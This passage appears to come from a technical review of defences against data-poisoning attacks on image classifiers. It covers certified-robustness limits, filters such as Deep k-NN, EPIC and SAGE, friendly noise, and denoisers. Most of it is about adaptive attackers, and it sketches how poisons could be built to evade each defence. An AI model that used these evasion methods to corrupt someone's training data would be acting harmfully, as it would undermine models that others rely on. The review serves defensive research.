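With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.9$, the limit is about 0.32. Changing all 3,072 pixel values of a single poison by 0.1 gives a perturbation of length $0.1 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 5.5$. The guarantee is therefore far too small to cover even one poison at the budget used in the polytope papers, let alone five or 500. Raising $\sigma$ extends the guarantee but lowers accuracy, which ranged from 92% down to 58% in the main certification test. That test also required training 10,000 networks, which took 1.7 days on one A100 graphics card.

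The protection in the table is an experimental result from a single cleaning and training run. Hong and colleagues can prove much less protection than they observe. They suggest that either the proof is too cautious or current attacks are much weaker than the best possible ones.

### Attackers who know the defence

The second possibility is worrying, because almost all of these tests used poisons made without considering the defence. Aghakhani and colleagues acknowledge this and point out an obvious weakness in each of the two filters they tested. The attacker can counter Deep k-NN by placing extra poisons next to the existing ones, so that they vote for each other's labels. The attacker can counter the centroid filter by adding poisons until the centre of the class moves. Their test with 25 poisons shows that this works even when the attacker doesn't intend it.

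*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* and Han and colleagues both discuss attackers who know the defence, but neither tests one. To evade EPIC, which drops isolated images, an attacker would want poisons with similar gradients. To evade SAGE, which looks for images that resemble known poisons, the attacker would want poisons that differ from one another. Han and colleagues expect such variety to make each poison less effective. It may weaken Bullseye Polytope less than other attacks, because Bullseye Polytope's loss doesn't penalise spread among the poisons. A victim who used both defences might leave the attacker with no good option, but nobody seems to have tried combining them.

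Liu and colleagues ran an adaptive test, but with the backdoor attack Sleeper Agent rather than a polytope attack. They let the attacker include friendly noise and random noise while making the poisons. Success against the defended victim rose from 21.5% to about 31%, which is within the variation between runs. This experiment is stronger than their argument that an attacker can't prepare for random noise because there are too many possible patterns. An attacker only needs to average over a sample of patterns, as BP-3x already does with dropout.

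*What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) describes a defence in which the victim makes new poisons throughout training and adds them to the training batches, so that the network learns to resist them. The paper reports that this defence withstands adaptive attacks. In the EPIC paper's test on TinyImageNet, it cut Bullseye Polytope's success rate from 40% to 0%, but it also lowered accuracy from 61.8% to 53.5% and increased training time from one hour to seven.

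An attacker facing a denoiser could run the poisons through a similar diffusion model at each optimisation step and optimise the denoised output. Hong and colleagues tested only existing attacks, none of which did this. They ask future researchers to treat their defence as a baseline that stronger attacks should work against.
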